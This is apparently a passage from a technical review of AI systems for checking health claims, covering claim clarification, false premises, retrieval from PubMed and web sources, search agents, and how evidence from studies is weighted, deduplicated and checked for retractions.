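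The experts' agreement varied across the parts of the form. Kappa was 0.71 on whether an abstract studied the right intervention, 0.42 on the population and only 0.20 on the outcome. People name the drug they are asking about but describe the result they hope for loosely. One poster with cystic fibrosis had read that pineapple juice was "good for sinus issues", and the experts could not tell whether this meant relief within days or a gradual improvement. When the experts relied on their own knowledge instead of the abstracts, kappa fell to −0.18, which is worse than chance.

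Joseph and colleagues give four reasons why trials cannot settle many of the claims that people make:

1. Some claims contain no intervention. One early post asked whether people with a certain sleep disorder have hallucinations, and researchers cannot assign anyone to a treatment to find out.
2. Some interventions, such as smoking, would be unethical to test.
3. Some combinations are too specific to be practical. One woman believed that Trikafta, a cystic fibrosis drug, had caused her severe premenstrual symptoms, and the experts thought a trial of exactly that was unlikely and possibly unethical.
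4. Some trials would be possible, but their results would be of too little use to medicine for anyone to run them.

The grapefruit example, which was not among the final five claims, shows the difficulty. A person with epilepsy asked whether grapefruit changes how the drugs oxcarbazepine and levetiracetam work. No randomised trial has examined this, and one may not be feasible. But pharmacologists usually study such interactions by measuring drug levels in the blood, and publish the results in drug references. Although "No relevant abstracts" was the right label for a collection of trials, it would be a poor answer to the patient. Joseph and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of evidence, including cohort studies and case reports, as long as the system shows users how strong each kind is.

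Five claims are too few to estimate how often health claims are uncheckable, and the final five came from only two forums, for ADHD and cystic fibrosis. The experts also did not search for evidence themselves, so a better search might have found useful evidence. The study gives better evidence of why informed people disagree than of how often they do.

### False premises inside a question

A question can contain a claim without stating it. "How much vitamin D will stop my healthy 65-year-old father breaking a hip?" assumes that vitamin D prevents hip fractures in people like him. A system that looks only for statements will miss this claim and may suggest a dose without checking it.

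The ADHD example from Joseph and colleagues has a premise that is harder to see. A woman wrote that her ADHD medication, methylphenidate, stopped working in the last ten days of her menstrual cycle. Her doctor had suggested contraceptive pills, but she didn't want them and mentioned herbs "proven to be helping with regulating the cycle". Joseph and colleagues chose to check the claim about herbs. The experts disagreed about whether "regulating" meant easing symptoms or skipping periods. They also thought she was wrong that the cycle affects the medication, but disagreed about whether a false premise should count against the claim about herbs.

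Decontextualising this claim would make matters worse. "Herbs regulate the menstrual cycle" is easier to search for, but a verdict of "supported" would seem to confirm the woman's theory without helping her with her medication. The experts' correction also needs evidence, since clinicians have described small groups of women whose stimulants worked less well before their periods. A system should check a premise like any other claim before telling a patient she is mistaken.

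Splitting a question into smaller claims can expose a premise that the wording directly implies, as with the father's vitamin D, but not one that depends on the whole story, as in the ADHD post. A more promising method is to ask the model what would have to be true for the question to make sense, check each answer, and address any false premise before answering the question.

In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, Chen, Wass and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models multiple-choice questions about vaccines. The models were right on 93.0% of the questions about common misconceptions, their best category, which suggests that they can recognize many of the corrections. But those questions asked about the misconception directly and offered the correction as an option, so the result doesn't show whether a model would detect the same misconception in the background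 of a question about something else. To test that, a builder could write each falsehood twice, once as a direct question and once as an unstated premise, and compare the scores. The test also needs questions with true premises, because otherwise a model that objected to every premise would score highest.

### Asking for a missing detail

In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) tested whether a model can help a patient complete a question. They invented a 23-year-old woman who thinks she might be pregnant and writes that she takes only "acne capsules". The capsules are isotretinoin, a retinoid that can cause severe birth defects. A co-author who had been treated for acne helped write the scenario.

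A second prompt told each model to act as a medical expert and list what other information it would need. GPT-4o's list covered seven topics and included the question of which acne medicine she was taking. The list from OpenBioLLM-70B, an open model built for medicine, covered six topics, including contraception and missed periods, but had no question about the medicine. The woman then added only the word "isotretinoin" to her question.

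GPT-4o had help that a patient might not give it. It listed the missing information because it was prompted to, and few worried patients would think to write such a prompt. The co-author also recognised that the medicine was the dangerous one of the seven topics. A patient who didn't know about the risk might have filled in a different topic.

The completed question did not guarantee a safe answer. Three pharmacists thought that the woman should stop taking isotretinoin immediately, without waiting for a pregnancy test. The advice early in GPT-4o's answer was to stop after a positive test, but at the end it was to stop at once. When Ryan and colleagues asked the model to look for contradictions, it did not find this one. The answer also understated the importance of folic acid.

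An answer's score can depend on how it is split into claims. The pharmacists divided that answer into 16 claims and rated 13 true and 3 mostly true, while each model found 13 claims and rated all of them true. Scores from two systems are therefore comparable only if both systems start from the same list of claims.

The experiment shows that one word can determine whether an answer is safe. It covered one scenario and used models from 2024, so it cannot show how often current models ask the right question.

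### When a model has the details but ignores them

Chen, Wass and colleagues' vaccine benchmark has 1,886 questions covering 14 vaccines in English, Spanish and Chinese. The researchers checked the answers against official guidance and published research. Average accuracy was 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. Questions about dosing and recommendations, the largest category, were among the hardest, with 82.5% accuracy.

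The researchers then classified a sample of 150 wrong answers. In 49%, the model had overgeneralised, choosing a broadly true statement over the rule for that vaccine. Another 32% were errors about the interval between doses, the patient's age or a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment). In one case, a model recommended two doses for people aged 15 or over, who need three. In another, a model missed that pregnancy rules out a live vaccine. Chen, Wass and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions may encourage vague answers. They tested the models in October 2024 and July 2025, so newer ones may do better.

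As in the loose claim about calcium, a detail is missing in these errors, but here the person supplied it and the model discarded it. Filling in PICO therefore helps only if something makes the system use the details entered. For vaccines, Chen, Wass and colleagues recommend storing schedules as tables that software can read. A program can then look up the patient's age, country and previous doses, and the language model only has to explain the result.

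### Conversation or verdict

Joseph and colleagues conclude that fact-checking should be a dialogue in which the system asks what the person means and looks for mistaken assumptions. If it found no evidence on the original claim, it would suggest a related one that it could check, or decline to answer. They also argue that verdict labels are subjective even when the claim is clear. For example, if pineapple juice helps sinuses but only slowly, the claim that it works within days is false, but one expert may call this a small inaccuracy and another a harmful promise. During the study, experts who had chosen different labels often accepted each other's explanations.

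One reason to keep verdicts is the volume of claims. An expert who spends 20 minutes on each claim would need more than 330 hours for 1,000 posts. Verdicts let a health agency sort the posts first and send the doubtful or dangerous ones to a person. The agency can also reuse a careful verdict when the same claim comes back. A conversation needs somebody to answer the questions, and a moderator cannot interview everyone who has seen a viral post. Joseph and colleagues accept that speed and scale are the main weaknesses of their proposal, which they have not built.

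Ryan and colleagues' other experiment supports giving verdicts on precise claims. They gave the models 20 short statements about medicines, such as "Trifluoperazine is safe in patients with phaeochromocytoma", which names both the drug and the patients. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 and OpenBioLLM-70B on 19. The test was easy in one respect, because half the statements were true, half were false and none was unclear. The Reddit study was biased towards hard cases, because its claims came from patients describing complicated problems. Neither study compared a dialogue with a verdict on the same claims, so neither shows that dialogue should replace verdicts altogether. The evidence fits the narrower conclusion that verdicts are useful for complete claims but misleading for incomplete ones.

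A system can combine the two by asking a question only when the answer could change the verdict. To find out, it fills each gap in the claim with a few realistic values and checks every version. For the claim that vitamin D prevents falls in a healthy 65-year-old living at home, the USPSTF found no significant effect at either low or high doses, so the system doesn't need to ask about the dose. For the 84-year-old mother, the verdict depends on whether she is deficient, so the system should ask. If nobody can answer, it can publish both verdicts with their conditions.

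The system should give urgent advice before asking any questions. If a woman who may be pregnant takes "acne capsules", it should tell her at once to stop taking them if they are isotretinoin. Before reusing a stored verdict, the system should compare the population, dose and outcome as well as the wording. Otherwise a healthy 65-year-old could receive a verdict meant for a severely deficient nursing-home resident.

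## Choosing sources and retrieving evidence

Once a claim is precise enough to check, a system has to find documents that can settle it. Many verdicts go wrong at this stage. Deka and Singh tested language models on 1,752 health claims. The models' macro-F1 averaged 0.648 with the reference evidence, but fell to 0.343 with passages from a search of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers. With no evidence, it was 0.331.

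### From claim to passages

One claim in the HealthFC data set is that heat patches containing capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, help with neck pain. The correct verdict is "refuted", but a system can reach it only if its search finds the right trial.

Software prepares the collection before anyone submits a claim. In *VerifAI*, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026) describe a search engine built on 25.5 million PubMed abstracts. They joined each title to its abstract. They also split long texts at the ends of sentences, because the model that converted the text into vectors could process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

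The system then writes a query, such as "capsaicin patch neck pain" for the capsaicin claim. The query leaves out "help" because a trial that found no benefit is as relevant as one that found some.

The first search has to be fast, since it covers millions of documents. A search by words usually ranks them with a formula called BM25, which favours rare words and corrects for length. A search by meaning compares vectors. A hybrid search does both and adds the scores. Košprdić and colleagues first divide each score by the highest one in its own search, so that the two are comparable:

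hybrid score = 0.7 × (word score / best word score) + 0.3 × (meaning score / best meaning score)

Suppose a paper has a word score of 12 and the highest meaning score of any paper, and the highest word score is 20. Its hybrid score is 0.7 × (12/20) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72.

A slower model, the re-ranker, then processes the claim together with each of the leading candidates and reorders them. It can move a good paper from fortieth place to first but cannot recover one that the first search missed.

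Finally, the system puts the top passages into the language model's prompt. Including more passages makes it less likely to miss the decisive study but adds noise. Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, tried from 1 to 20 documents and settled on ten, from which they kept the ten sentences closest to the claim.

### Searching by words or by meaning

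For the capsaicin claim, Vladika and Matthes got the right verdict only with keyword search. That search found a trial in which a 0.1% capsaicin patch did no better than a placebo patch for chronic neck pain. Semantic search found trials of a much stronger 8% patch for the nerve pain that can follow shingles. That patch worked, so the system returned "supported". Semantic search can also retrieve the wrong paper when names are similar. For a claim about the protein TMEM27, it returned a paper about TMEM2.

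Searching by meaning helps when a paper and a claim use different words for the same thing, which is common in medicine because diseases and drugs often have several names. In Vladika and Matthes's tests, it led to a higher score than searching by words in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was a PubMed search for claims from Twitter, where the informal wording may have made the vectors less accurate.

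Košprdić and colleagues found the opposite when they tested their engine on 5,049 biomedical questions for which experts had listed the relevant papers. Precision, adjusted for the number of relevant papers per question, was 28.7% when searching by words and 14.4% when searching by meaning. The hybrid search did best, at 30.8%. The two results are compatible, since Vladika and Matthes used a vector model built for biomedical text and scored the final verdicts. Košprdić and colleagues used a general model with compressed vectors, because a search with uncompressed vectors took 30 seconds. A hybrid search is the safer choice for a builder who can't test both methods on their own claims.

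PubMed's own search engine did worst in that comparison, with 12.0% at best. It works better with a few well-chosen terms than with a full question, so a system that relies on it needs to rewrite the claim carefully.

### PubMed, Wikipedia or the whole web

Vladika and Matthes also compared three sources: 20.6 million PubMed abstracts, 6.6 million Wikipedia articles and the snippets Google displays under its results. They used the same small NLI model to predict verdicts from each source. They concluded that PubMed suits specialised research claims and Wikipedia suits everyday health questions.

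Their examples show why Wikipedia can be a useful source. When the system checked whether regular vitamin C prevents colds, the Wikipedia passage stated that it does not, according to a Cochrane review (a systematic review from a respected international network). The PubMed passage also came from a Cochrane review, but the selected sentence was about shorter and milder colds and suggested that patients might try the vitamin. Although the source was excellent, the system had picked the wrong sentence and returned "supported". Wikipedia, however, can be too general. For a claim that macrolides, a group of antibiotics, protect against heart attacks, the search found only a description of their chemistry.

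The scores are weaker evidence than the examples. Vladika and Matthes label them macro-F1, but they match the F1 for "supported" alone, which a system can raise by labelling every claim "supported". The table below shows how many false claims were caught, calculated from the published precision and recall for HealthFC. That test had 202 supported claims and 125 refuted ones.

| Evidence | F1 for "supported" | False claims caught, of 125 |
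|---|---|---|
| Reference evidence | 0.819 | about 84 |
| Wikipedia, by meaning | 0.765 | about 25 |
| Google snippets | 0.745 | about 12 |
| PubMed, by meaning | 0.720 | about 23 |
| PubMed, by words | 0.697 | about 30 |
| None, always answering "supported" | 0.764 | 0 |

Wikipedia's leading score is no better than the score from calling every claim true. The PubMed keyword search has the lowest F1 in the table but caught more false claims than any other search. None of the searches performed nearly as well as the reference evidence, so the comparison shows how often they all failed to find a refutation more clearly than it shows which source is best.

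Another problem with Google's results is that they can include the sentence a claim was derived from. SciFact's claims derive from sentences in PubMed papers, and Google found those sentences. Its snippets scored 0.827 on SciFact, almost the same as the reference evidence. On other claims, a snippet often gives a website's verdict instead of evidence. Vladika and Matthes also left out every claim labelled "not enough information", so their results can't show which source is best for identifying questions with no known answer.

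### Restricting the search to approved sites

Developers can limit a web search to a list of trusted sites. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, using 130 questions based on the guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology. They put each question four times to three models from Perplexity, an AI search company. The models first searched the open web and then only the academy's website and its journals' website. Neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced it.

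| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, approved sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The weakest model gained the most, and its answers had half the odds of a higher rating when they cited at least one unprofessional source, such as a blog or a news site. That link may not be entirely causal, since a hard question can lead to both a poor answer and a wider search. For the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so the list mostly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians that searches only biomedical literature, was correct 82% of the time.

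These gains are probably larger than most health services could expect. The questions came from the academy's guidelines and the approved sites publish those guidelines, so the researchers knew that the list contained the answers. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a harder test that uses the same questions with European guidelines. They also point out that neurology has good guidelines in a few known places. A system checking a rumour about a new supplement may find nothing on any approved site, and must then return "not enough evidence" or search elsewhere.

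A single list of sources will not suit every specialty. Masanneck and colleagues propose adding a source selector, a small program or model that reads the question and picks the list, but they have not tested it. The selector would send a question about seizures to neurology guidelines and one about vaccines to a national immunisation schedule.

### Clinics among the sources

On the open web, the page that best matches a health claim may belong to a company that sells the treatment. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that researchers asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and also asked about autism and cerebral palsy. Stem-cell treatments for these conditions are unproven, but clinics in many countries sell them.

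Researchers ran 540 queries from five cities, including London, New York and Toronto, and collected 5,025 links. Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of the links, businesses selling treatments for 23.4%, and government and other public institutions for only 3.7%.

The share of cited sources that were for-profit providers differed greatly between the chatbots: 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. A high share is therefore avoidable, but it is unclear from these figures whether the search engine, the model or a filter made the difference.

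Of the links to businesses, 17.3% led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells and that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe that these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. A search that ranks pages by similarity is easy to exploit in this way, because a page can repeat the wording of a popular question without containing any evidence.

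The study counted links and did not grade the answers, so it can't show how often a chatbot recommended a treatment. A link to a clinic could accompany a warning. The lead author, Jeremy Snyder, is more concerned that chatbots present information as settled fact, with a small link to a source that looks reputable.

| Source | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Specific claims about treatments and risks | Strong and weak studies side by side; little on news or rumours |
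| Clinical guidelines | Whether a treatment is advisable, and for whom | No answer to many popular claims; some are outdated |
| Wikipedia | Common questions that reviews have settled | Often too general |
| Open web | News events, products and new rumours | Advertising, and other people's verdicts |
| Approved list | Answers to the public in a well-defined field | Nothing beyond what the list covers |

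A public service could sensibly search an approved list of guidelines and systematic reviews first, then PubMed. The open web is useful for finding out what a rumour refers to, but a seller's page should never count as evidence that the product works.

### What CARE-XAI shows about retrieval

In August 2026, Deka and Singh published the most detailed test of whether searching PubMed improves verdicts. CARE-XAI, their combination of five data sets, uses three labels: supported, contradicted and unaddressed. Their system rewrote each claim as a PubMed query, downloaded the titles and abstracts, re-ranked them and put the top-ranked ones into the prompt. Deka and Singh ran the searches once and stored the results, so every model received the same passages.

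| System | Reads | Best macro-F1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on CARE-XAI | Claim only | 0.560 | 0.547 |
| Language model trained on CARE-XAI | Claim only | 0.483 | 0.447 |
| Language model without that training | Claim only | 0.450 | 0.394 |
| Language model without that training | Claim and PubMed passages | 0.431 | 0.385 |

The classifier read no evidence, so it could only use what it had learned about claims in training, and it had no evidence to show a reader. Its lead over the language models therefore does not make it a good fact-checker. The language models also had the harder task of writing out evidence and an explanation along with the verdict.

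The best scores with and without retrieval came from different models, so they are hard to compare directly. Qwen3.5-9B, the best model with retrieval, scored 0.431 with the same basic prompt whether or not it had PubMed passages. The larger Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 0.450 to 0.393 when it received them. On average, retrieval lowered scores slightly, but this difference disappeared when Deka and Singh removed test claims that overlapped with the rest of the data. They tested only open models with at most 35 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may make better use of the same passages.

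To find the cause, Deka and Singh asked some systems for the label alone and changed only what they read.

| System | Claim only | With PubMed passages | With reference evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 0.547 | 0.386 | 0.692 |
| Language models, label only | 0.331 | 0.343 | 0.648 |

The reference evidence nearly doubled the language models' score, so they could use good evidence. The PubMed passages provided only about 4% of that gain, which suggests that most of the problem is finding the evidence rather than reading it. But the models scored 0.648 even with the reference evidence, so a perfect search would still leave many errors. That score may also overstate the models' ability, since more than half of the claims come from PUBHEALTH, whose articles can reveal the verdict.

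The search returned documents for 87% of the claims. Deka and Singh had a record of the source paper for 477 claims, but it appeared in the top ten results for only 22% of them. Nearly all of these successes were in PubMedQA, whose claims come directly from PubMed papers. The search found none of the 90 source papers for SciFact, which is suspicious because those papers are also in PubMed. SciFact uses a different numbering system for its papers, so the zero may reflect mismatched identifiers rather than failed searches.

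### Measuring how much retrieval helps

A passage can be on the right subject and still make the verdict worse. Deka and Singh's measure, Bio-GRACE, compares the effect of the retrieved text with the effect of the reference evidence. A classifier judges each claim three times, and the measure uses the probability it gives to the correct label each time:

recovery = (probability with retrieved text − probability from the claim alone) / (probability with reference evidence − probability from the claim alone)

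In an invented example, the correct label for a claim is "refuted". The classifier gives that label a probability of 0.40 from the claim alone, 0.30 with the retrieved text, and 0.80 with the reference evidence. The recovery is (0.30 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40), or −0.25, which means the retrieved text made the prediction worse by a quarter as much as the reference evidence improved it. If the retrieved text had raised the probability to 0.70, the recovery would have been 0.75.

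The measure limits each result to between −1 and 1, because otherwise a claim on which the reference evidence raised the probability by only 0.01 could outweigh hundreds of others. It then averages the results over the claims on which the reference evidence helped at all, about two thirds of the total, so it leaves out any harm that retrieval did to the rest.

Average recovery was negative for all three types of classifier, from −0.110 to −0.204. With BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical papers, retrieval corrected 13.5% of the verdicts and spoiled 28.2%. The averages hide large differences between the data sets:

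| Data set | Test claims | Recovery (classifiers) | Language models' macro-F1, claim only | With PubMed passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 105 | 0.676 | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact | 90 | 0.435 | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthVer | 510 | −0.030 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| HealthFC | 73 | −0.222 | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| PUBHEALTH | 974 | −0.378 | 0.257 | 0.224 |

PubMed helped most with claims that came from research papers. This is close to a best case, because the search could often find the paper behind a PubMedQA claim, and a rumour on social media has no such paper. PUBHEALTH contains many claims about news events, including one that blamed a "Deep State" plot for a train crash involving members of the US Congress. A language model labelled this claim "contradicted" from the claim alone and "unaddressed" after reading PubMed abstracts. The benchmark counts this change as harm from retrieval, but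 the second label was accurate for the abstracts, and PubMed was the wrong source to search for this claim.

The HealthFC results show why a builder shouldn't rely on Bio-GRACE alone. Bio-GRACE is negative on HealthFC, but the same passages raised the language models' score from 0.335 to 0.471. The measure needs a probability for each label, which Deka and Singh had only for the classifiers, and a passage that worsens a small classifier's predictions can still help a language model. A builder whose users ask questions like those in HealthFC therefore has reason to keep PubMed and test it with the language model that will use the retrieved passages.

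Deka and Singh tested one search method on one database, and they warn against treating the result as a general failure of RAG. Their candidate papers came from PubMed's own search engine, the weakest option in Košprdić and colleagues' comparison, and a re-ranker cannot recover papers that the search missed. They also did not search guidelines, health agencies or news reports, which would suit many PUBHEALTH claims better.

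### Searching only when it helps

If retrieval helps with some claims and harms others, a system could decide for each claim whether to use it. Deka and Singh simulated this selective retrieval with their stored results. They used the PubMed passages for PubMedQA and SciFact, where recovery was positive, and the claim alone for the other three data sets. The classifiers' average macro-F1 rose from 0.547 without retrieval to 0.567. The language models reached 0.381, up from 0.343 when they always used the passages.

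These gains are small, and a live system could not repeat them directly. The simulation used the name of each claim's data set, which is not available for a claim from a member of the public. It also used results on the same test claims to select where to retrieve evidence, which favours the method.

A live system would need a signal it can observe. One candidate is the re-ranker's score for the best passage, which averaged 8.5 on PubMedQA and −0.4 on PUBHEALTH. A low score suggests that the collection contains nothing on the claim. However, the score does not always match recovery. HealthFC had the second-highest average score but negative recovery, and five data sets are too few to set a threshold.

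When the system in the simulation skipped retrieval, it judged the claim from memory. This may improve a benchmark score, but it leaves a health service with no evidence to cite. If a PubMed search gives poor results, the system should instead try another source, such as guidelines for a question about treatment or news archives for a question about an event. If those fail too, it should return "not enough evidence" or pass the claim to a person.

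### Agents that choose their next search

A search agent is a language model that works in a loop, deciding at each step whether to search again, open a page, or stop and give a verdict. With the capsaicin claim, an agent might start with "capsaicin patch pain" and find the trials on shingles. Because those trials tested a stronger patch for a different condition, it could then search for "capsaicin 0.1% patch neck pain placebo" and open the trial that found no benefit. Before stopping, it should look for trials that found the opposite. A fixed system would have to base its verdict on the first set of results.

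In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to search for evidence and choose which pages to read. The search tool returns a ranked list of links with snippets. The model picks a page and specifies what information to look for, and a second model summarises the page with a focus on that information. The first model can use the tools up to 30 times per claim. On average, it made about seven searches and opened two or three pages.

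The hardest thing to teach an agent is when to stop. Wang and colleagues first trained the model on examples of successful checks, in which a stronger model had corrected faulty steps before they took effect. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and is rewarded for good results. Most of the reward depended on a correct verdict, with a small bonus for correct checks that used fewer steps. Checks with three steps or fewer received no bonus, so the bonus did not encourage stopping after a single search. On a set of claims about numbers, the reinforcement learning stage cut the share of searches and page visits that were exact repeats from 8.3% to 0.2%.

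Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking websites and removed every page that was undated or newer than the claim, to keep leaked evidence out of the test. A live health service needs different rules because it should prefer the newest guidance and may need an undated page.

An agent also has more opportunities to go wrong, since each extra search can bring in another clinic's page or another study of the wrong patients. On HealthFC, web search lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 61.5% to 55.9%. A builder can reduce the risk by restricting the agent's search tool to the approved list of sources, while still letting the agent choose its queries. The system should also save every query and every page the agent opened, so that if the verdict is wrong, an editor can check whether the agent missed the decisive study or misread it.

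## Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict

A search often returns documents that disagree, and the system has to turn them into one verdict. The simplest method is to count how many support the claim and how many refute it, but this ignores the quality of each study. A better system judges each document separately, gives it a weight and combines the weighted judgements. If the result doesn't settle the claim, the system returns "not enough evidence".

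### Counting and weighing five studies

In an invented example, a system checks the claim "Supplement X lowers blood pressure in adults with high blood pressure" and finds five studies. The system first decides whether each study supports or refutes the claim. It then gives each study two scores from 0 to 1, one for quality (how well its design can show cause and effect) and one for relevance (how closely its patients, dose and outcome match the claim). It multiplies the two scores to get the study's weight.

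| Study | Result | Quality | Relevance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on rats | Supports | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Observational study of 5,000 adults | Supports | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Trial of 24 patients with no comparison group | Supports | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Randomised trial of 1,800 patients | Refutes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Randomised trial of 600 patients | Refutes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

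Three studies support the claim and two refute it, so a simple count gives the verdict "supported". When the studies are weighted, the supporting ones total 0.61 and the refuting ones 1.62, so the refuting studies account for 73% of the combined weight. If the system requires 70% for a firm verdict, it returns "refuted".

The scores are judgements, and a small change to one can change the verdict. Raising the observational study's quality to 0.6 would lower the refuting share to 68%, making the verdict "not enough evidence". A builder should therefore tune the scores on claims with known verdicts. HealthFC is useful for this because it also rates the strength of the evidence behind each supported or refuted verdict as low, medium or high.

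A trial that finds no benefit may have been too small to detect one, so it does not always refute a claim. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), which uses 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources, labels such results "uncertain" rather than "false". In the example, the two randomised trials count as refutations only if they were large enough to rule out a worthwhile effect.

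The same paper reports that the grades language models output for studies do not reflect the strength of the evidence, even though the models' internal representations contain that information. It is safer to grade each study by fixed rules, using the study type from the PubMed record and the number of patients from the abstract.

Shares also hide how little evidence there is. If the search had found only the rat experiment, 100% of the weight would support the claim. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues ran into this problem with an NLI model that compared five sentences with each claim. They weighted the sentences by relevance alone:

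support score = sum of (relevance × probability of entailment)

contradiction score = sum of (relevance × probability of contradiction)

The system returned a firm verdict if either score made up at least 52% of the two combined. On 166 development claims, this method reached a macro-F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.57 using only the most relevant sentence. But those claims were all either supported or contradicted. In the main test, the method recognised only 5% of the claims that lacked enough evidence. For one such claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, and the remaining 3% favoured support just enough for a "supported" verdict. Also requiring a minimum total weight would prevent many such errors.

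### CER, a system with a trained final judge

Barone, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Evidence and Reasoning for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, describe a system called CER that uses a trained classifier instead of a fixed formula. It works in three stages:

1. A search of PubMed abstracts finds the sentences closest to the claim, by words or by meaning.
2. Mixtral-8x22B, an open language model from the French company Mistral, reads the claim and the sentences. It writes a label and a justification of up to 200 words.
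3. A smaller classifier, such as PubMedBERT, reads the claim, the sentences and the justification, and returns "true", "false" or "insufficient evidence".

One claim was "A deficiency of folate increases blood levels of homocysteine." Mixtral's justification was that the body needs folate to process homocysteine and that supplements lower homocysteine levels. In CER, this text is only an input to the classifier, whose label can replace Mixtral's.

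On HealthFC, CER's best macro-F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.41 for Mixtral alone. Much of the gain probably came from training the classifier on HealthFC claims, because an untrained classifier in the same system reached only 0.55. An earlier system by HealthFC's makers scored 0.68, and the test set of 151 claims is too small to show that CER is better.

Barone and colleagues attribute much of CER's success to retrieval and report a score of 0.41 without it. But that is also the score of Mixtral alone, so the comparison appears to remove the trained classifier as well as the evidence. In another test, removing the instruction to act as a doctor lowered the score more than removing the evidence did, which is hard to believe if nothing else changed.

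CER has no separate step for assessing study quality. The classifier might learn to give more weight to words like "randomised", but nothing in the design ensures this. Mixtral's prompt also includes instructions both to use only the retrieved evidence and to "generate new information" from it, which could lead the model to add claims that no study supports.

### Several papers from one trial

Even well-chosen weights mislead if the same patients count twice. A large trial often produces a main report and later papers on subgroups, side effects or longer follow-up. In the invented example, two more papers on the same 24-patient trial would raise the supporting total from 0.61 to 1.15 and lower the refuting share to 58%. The verdict would change from "refuted" to "not enough evidence", even though the papers added no new patients.

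In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make this mistake. One of their cases was the claim that the migraine drug erenumab reduces how often people have migraines. The models started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The possible additions were a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

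In the recognition task, a model received both papers and had to pick the one that added independent evidence. In the aggregation task, it received only one of them, reassessed the claim and recorded whether the new paper was independent corroboration. The researchers repeated each call five times.

In the recognition task, GPT-5.5 picked the separate trial in all 30 calls across three such cases. But in the aggregation task, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 calls. It did not make this mistake with exact copies of a paper.

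Being able to recognise a shared trial was therefore not enough to prevent double counting. But the two tasks were run in separate calls, so the experiment does not show whether a model would do better if its prompt included its own recognition answer. In two later cases, an explicit instruction to group papers by trial reduced GPT-5.5's errors from four in five calls to none, and the model still credited the separate trial every time. The much smaller Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B made the error in every call, with or without the instruction.

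The wording of the prompts may explain part of GPT-5.5's inconsistency. The recognition prompt states that a follow-up paper from the same trial is not independent, but the printed aggregation prompt does not define independence. The full study covered only 14 hand-picked clinical topics, so it can't show how common the error is. Double counting doesn't always change the verdict, because one good trial may be enough to support a claim.

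Developers don't have to rely on the model to recognize papers that report the same trial. Most recent trials have a registration number, such as NCT02456740 for STRIVE. Software can group papers by that number before the model reads them, then give each trial a single weight. Papers without a number have to be compared by author, date and number of patients.

### Retracted papers

A journal retracts a paper when serious errors or misconduct make its findings unreliable. The text usually stays online, so a fact-checking system can still score a retracted trial highly for quality and relevance. In 2010 *The Lancet* retracted a 1998 paper that had suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, but the system can still find and quote it.

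Language models are poor at spotting retractions from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models, without internet access, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. GPT OSS 120B wrongly said that 82% had not been retracted, compared with 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 72B. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason.

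There were only 28 false alarms in a test of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, but a model that nearly always answers "not retracted" will raise few of them.

Looking up whether a paper has been retracted is more reliable than relying on the model's memory. PubMed marks retracted papers, and the Retraction Watch database covers other fields too. The system should check a paper's status each time it uses the paper, because a journal may retract it years after the system stored a copy. When the system uses a systematic review, it should also check the included trials, since a journal may have retracted one after the review included it.

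### When sound studies disagree

Some disagreements between studies disappear on closer reading. The two trials of calcium and vitamin D, for example, can both be right because their participants were so different. When studies still disagree after accounting for the patients, dose and outcome, the system has to decide which one deserves more trust.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with two to four PubMed abstracts. They divided the questions into four groups and compared each model's main conclusion with one that reviewers had approved. In this test, the models were told which group each question belonged to and how to handle it. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the models.

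| What the abstracts contain | Questions | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible findings | 1,440 | 84–96% |
| A conflict that study conditions explain | 901 | 72–93% |
| A conflict that study conditions do not explain | 780 | 4–34% |
| Too little evidence to answer | 481 | 53–100% |

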